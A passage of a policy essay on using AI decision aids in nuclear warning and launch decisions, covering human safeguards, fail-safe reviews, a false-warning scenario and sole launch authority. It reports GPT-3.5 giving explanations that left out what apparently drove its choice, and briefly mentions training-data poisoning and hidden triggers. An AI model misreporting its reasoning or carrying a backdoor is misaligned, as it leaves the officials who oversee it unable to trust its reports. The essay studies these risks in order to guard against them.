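The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation wants decision-makers to have tools for assessing an AI's conclusions. They can ask a language model for its reasons, but the answer may not describe how the model reached its conclusion.

A language model writes an explanation as it writes any other text, by producing words likely to follow the text so far. Training can make its explanations sound plausible without making them accurate. The model calculates its answers using a vast number of numerical parameters, and Lin notes that people who inspect these parameters generally cannot translate them into rules they understand. In the North Korea test, GPT-3.5 often justified a launch with the early-warning data and left out the advice that had apparently changed its choice.

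Staff can learn more about what drives a model's estimate by changing the inputs. Suppose a model gives a 90% chance of attack and its explanation cites infrared data as the main reason. Analysts remove the infrared data and the figure falls only to 85%. They put the data back, remove an intelligence report about the enemy's mood, and the figure falls to 40%. The report affected the estimate far more than the explanation indicated. Because a model can give different answers to the same question, analysts would need many runs to be sure, and they should do most of this work before a crisis.

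Even an accurate explanation would not show that the data were true. Lin points out that people can recognise bad outputs only if they have some way to compare them with reality.

### Requirements for the people

Warning officers should record their own estimate before the software shows its figure. This prevents everyone from adopting the software's answer by default, and a similar design reduced overreliance in the experiment on choosing ingredients for meals. Pogrebna and Paul found that participants tended to accept AI output when it agreed with them ("It confirmed what we were already thinking") and to set it aside when it did not. Recording an estimate first could make this worse by giving an officer an answer to defend, so a different officer should compare the two estimates. Recording and comparing them might take twenty seconds.

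Training should include cases in which the aid reports an attack that is not happening and cases in which it misses a real one. In the North Korea experiment, seeing a single failure seems to have protected participants from following a false alarm. But officers who see too many staged failures may ignore a true warning, so instructors would have to keep the mix realistic and measure both kinds of error.

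Existing rules require a second person for most physical acts involving nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* describes the two-person rule as a strict requirement that no single person be able to launch or detonate a weapon. Coded locks and physical safety switches add further protection. None of these measures gives anyone the job of questioning the president's decision.

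An adviser needs more than permission to object. Participants in the European workshop said that they felt social pressure not to raise doubts once a group had reached a provisional consensus, and that confident speakers often influenced the outcome more than the data did. Whoever runs the emergency conference could ask a designated official for the case against launching before the president states a view. The official should be a person, because Congress confirms or promotes many senior advisers and can hold them to account. Nemeth's experiments found that an assigned critic persuades people less than a sincere one, so the official should be free to agree with the president after checking the evidence.

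Rehearsing without the decision aid helps staff stay able to use the fallback procedure when the aid fails. Specialists at the Washington meeting feared that people who relied on automation would lose skills and panic when it failed. Their fear is reasonable, though their report includes no measurements from nuclear staffs. Drills take up staff time and can be dangerous, since a test scenario on the live system caused the false alarm of November 1979. Staff should rehearse on separate equipment, and the president should take part, which few presidents seem to have done.

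### Testing, security and fail-safe reviews

A decision aid can pass its tests and still be unsafe. The European Leadership Network (2025) lists unreliability, opacity, vulnerability to cyberattack and possible misalignment with human values among the grave risks of AI in nuclear operations. An attacker could corrupt a model's training data or plant a hidden trigger that makes an otherwise safe model behave harmfully, and testers may never find the trigger. Governments would therefore have to control the training data and repeat the tests after every update, and the approved version would lag behind commercial ones.

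War on the Rocks proposes that states agree on a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch, borrowing from the safety regulation of civil nuclear power. A numerical limit would expose weak systems that a general promise of human oversight allows. But regulators would have to decide whether a launch that a president ordered because of a false warning counts as accidental. If it doesn't, a state could meet the limit while its decision aids became more dangerous. Counting such launches would require estimating how often presidents believe false warnings, and nobody has the data to calculate that.

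A fail-safe review is a periodic, independent examination of how nuclear weapons and related systems could lead to use by accident, by mistake or without authority. NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* records that the defence act for 2022 required the defence secretary to commission one. That review ended in 2024 with a briefing to Congress.

According to NTI's *AI Is Moving into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), AI undermines three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that human judgement stays central, and that engineers can test the technology adequately. NTI adds that developers of advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI. NTI campaigned for the 2022 review and has an interest in further reviews, but its argument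 is sound. A review that examined only launch equipment would miss a language model used in an intelligence office, even if the model's summaries ended up in the president's briefing.

A new review could trace every route by which AI output reaches decision-makers and identify who checks it at each step. It could also run the drill with unsound recommendations and record how many leaders approve them. The reviewers would have little to measure the results against. Participants at the Washington meeting knew of no agreed American guidance or metrics for judging AI in nuclear command. They did see an opportunity to design safeguards into new equipment, because much of the current equipment is too old to run AI.

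Each state can review its own systems without negotiating with anyone, which avoids the verification problem that Lin considers insoluble. NTI and its partners have held workshops with experts and officials from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan to encourage such reviews. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues instead that cooperative security agreements must turn the principle of human control into working safeguards. A national review does little to reassure a rival, especially if the results stay secret, but it can still find a dangerous fault. Publishing some of the technical work would help other states. NTI's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* recommended open publication of research on fail-safe methods for AI, as long as it does not endanger security.

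### One false warning, minute by minute

Suppose sunlight reflecting off clouds during a severe crisis produces a pattern that an American warning system has never recorded before. The software classifies it as 40 missiles leaving Russia. As in the earlier example of an alarm in a crisis, the infrared signal justifies an estimate of a 91% chance of attack. In the version without safeguards, the software also adds an intelligence report about Russian submarines, even though its starting estimate already took that report into account. Counting the report twice raises the estimate to 97%.

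The incoming missiles would take 30 minutes to arrive. If they were real, radars would start to detect them at minute 10. An order to launch the silo-based missiles would have to go out by minute 25.

| Minute | Without the safeguards | With the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A red display reads "attack, 97%". | Two officers study the infrared feed and each record "possible launch". The display then reads "91%, one satellite, no radar yet". |
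| 4 | NORAD's commander, who has seen only the combined figure, reports an attack with high confidence. | The commander reports both the software's figure and the officers' doubts, and says when radar evidence is due. |
| 8 | The president joins the call. Only the head of Strategic Command answers. | The president joins the head of Strategic Command and an official with the duty to raise objections. |
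| 9 | A 30-second briefing offers three strikes. | The briefing begins with waiting for the radars and calling Moscow, then covers the strikes. |
| 12 | The radars have detected nothing. The software treats this as a radar fault, and nobody mentions it. | The radars have detected nothing, and an officer tells the conference. The chance of attack falls to about 9%. |
| 14 | The president orders the smallest strike. | The official argues against launching. The president waits. |
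| 19 | American missiles leave their silos. | Moscow denies an attack, which proves little because an attacker would also deny it. |
| 25 | The missiles are on their way, and nobody can recall them. | The last chance to launch the silo-based missiles before impact passes. |
| 30 | No Russian warheads arrive. The American missiles are about 19 minutes from Russia. | No Russian warheads arrive. |

The fall to 9% assumes that the radars would detect 99% of real attacks. If they detect nothing, the odds of an attack fall by a factor of about 100, from roughly 10 to 1 in favour to 10 to 1 against. The president in the right-hand column still accepts a 9% risk of losing the silo-based missiles, but launching would carry a 91% risk of starting a nuclear war by mistake.

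If the attack had been real, waiting for the radars until minute 12 would still have left 13 minutes to give the order. The safeguards would have worked less well against a missile from a nearby submarine. With a flight time of 15 minutes, the order would have to go out by minute 10, so a confirmation at minute 12 would come too late. The safeguards can catch the fault in this example, but if the same error had also corrupted the radar data, the conference would have seen two sources agree.

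### Should one person decide?

These safeguards all improve the advice that reaches the president, but the president can ignore it. In *NC3 Decision Making*, Wellerstein (2019), a historian of nuclear weapons, considers it dangerous to give any one person authority over nuclear use. He finds it significant that a two-person rule is standard everywhere else in nuclear operations. He is less worried about an obviously insane president than about one who makes a terrible choice in a crisis or listens to belligerent advisers. Officers might refuse such an order, but he asks why nobody has made refusal a formal rule if people count on it.

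Wellerstein takes the case for sole authority seriously. One person can decide quickly. An enemy might try to disable a system that needed several people, or might doubt that they would agree to retaliate. Some people also believe that one person must make so grave a choice. Another argument is civilian control, though he points out that two civilians could provide it as well as one.

The reforms Wellerstein reviews differ mainly in who would hold the veto. A 1975 proposal would have required a majority of a committee of congressional leaders to approve any first use, which he considers unwieldy. Another would require the next two people in the line of succession to consent, but the president could decide alone if nobody could reach them in time. A third would have the attorney general confirm that the order was lawful. He doubts that legal review would prevent a rash strike, because American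 planners already regard many kinds of nuclear use as lawful.

Some other states may already require two people to authorize nuclear use. Wellerstein cites recent information that in Israel the prime minister and the defence minister must agree, and that another minister steps in when one person holds both posts. In China, the heads of two committees are thought to share the authority, but the same person currently heads both, so a second person is no longer needed.

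The value of a second person depends on how independently they judge. Suppose, as an invented example, that a president would order a strike on 10% of false warnings and a second official would make the same mistake equally often. If they judged independently and both had to agree, the chance of a mistaken launch would fall to 1%. If the official followed the president nine times out of ten, it would fall only to about 9%. Two people relying on the same faulty display could do just as badly.

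A veto also makes justified retaliation less likely. If two people would each independently approve it 90% of the time after a real attack, both would approve 81% of the time. That loss is easiest to accept for first use, where the president usually has time to consult and the country has not yet come under nuclear attack. Requiring one other elected or confirmed official to consent to first use seems the most defensible reform. This requirement would not help with a false warning if the law treated the launch as retaliation, so it would have to cover any launch before a nuclear explosion. The fallback to sole authority would need tight limits, because the emergency conference has often failed to reach advisers.

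### Giving up launch on warning

The Federation of American Scientists recommends comparing AI with other ways to gain time, including changes in doctrine, before adopting it. Faster assessment could save the president at most about three minutes. A president who did not plan to launch on warning would have no deadline at minute 25, and by minute 30 would know whether the attack was real.

Blair wanted to phase out silo-based missiles and rely on forces that could survive an attack. Wellerstein calls this perhaps the most radical of the reforms he discusses. Lin takes no position on whether to eliminate the missiles, but agrees that doing so would reduce the risk from false warnings, because nobody would need to launch them before an attack destroyed them.

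Waiting could leave retaliation after a real attack dependent on submarines, a successor with authority, and a network that still worked. Lin warns that AI combined with better sensors might make submarines easier to find, which would make relying on them riskier. States with smaller or more exposed arsenals than the United States are less able to wait in any case.

A smaller step would keep the silo-based missiles but remove launch on warning from the plans, checklists and drills. The president could still order it, but the procedure would no longer create pressure to do so. Rivals could not verify the change and might not believe it, but that matters less than it would for most arms control measures, because the president would gain the extra time either way.

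For the United States, with its submarines at sea, this change would probably do more to prevent a mistaken launch than any decision aid. It would also make the other safeguards easier to use, since without a deadline there is time for a second opinion or another sensor check. The aids would still need those safeguards, because a president who spent several days deciding whether to use nuclear weapons first could be misled by a confident but mistaken account of what the enemy intended.
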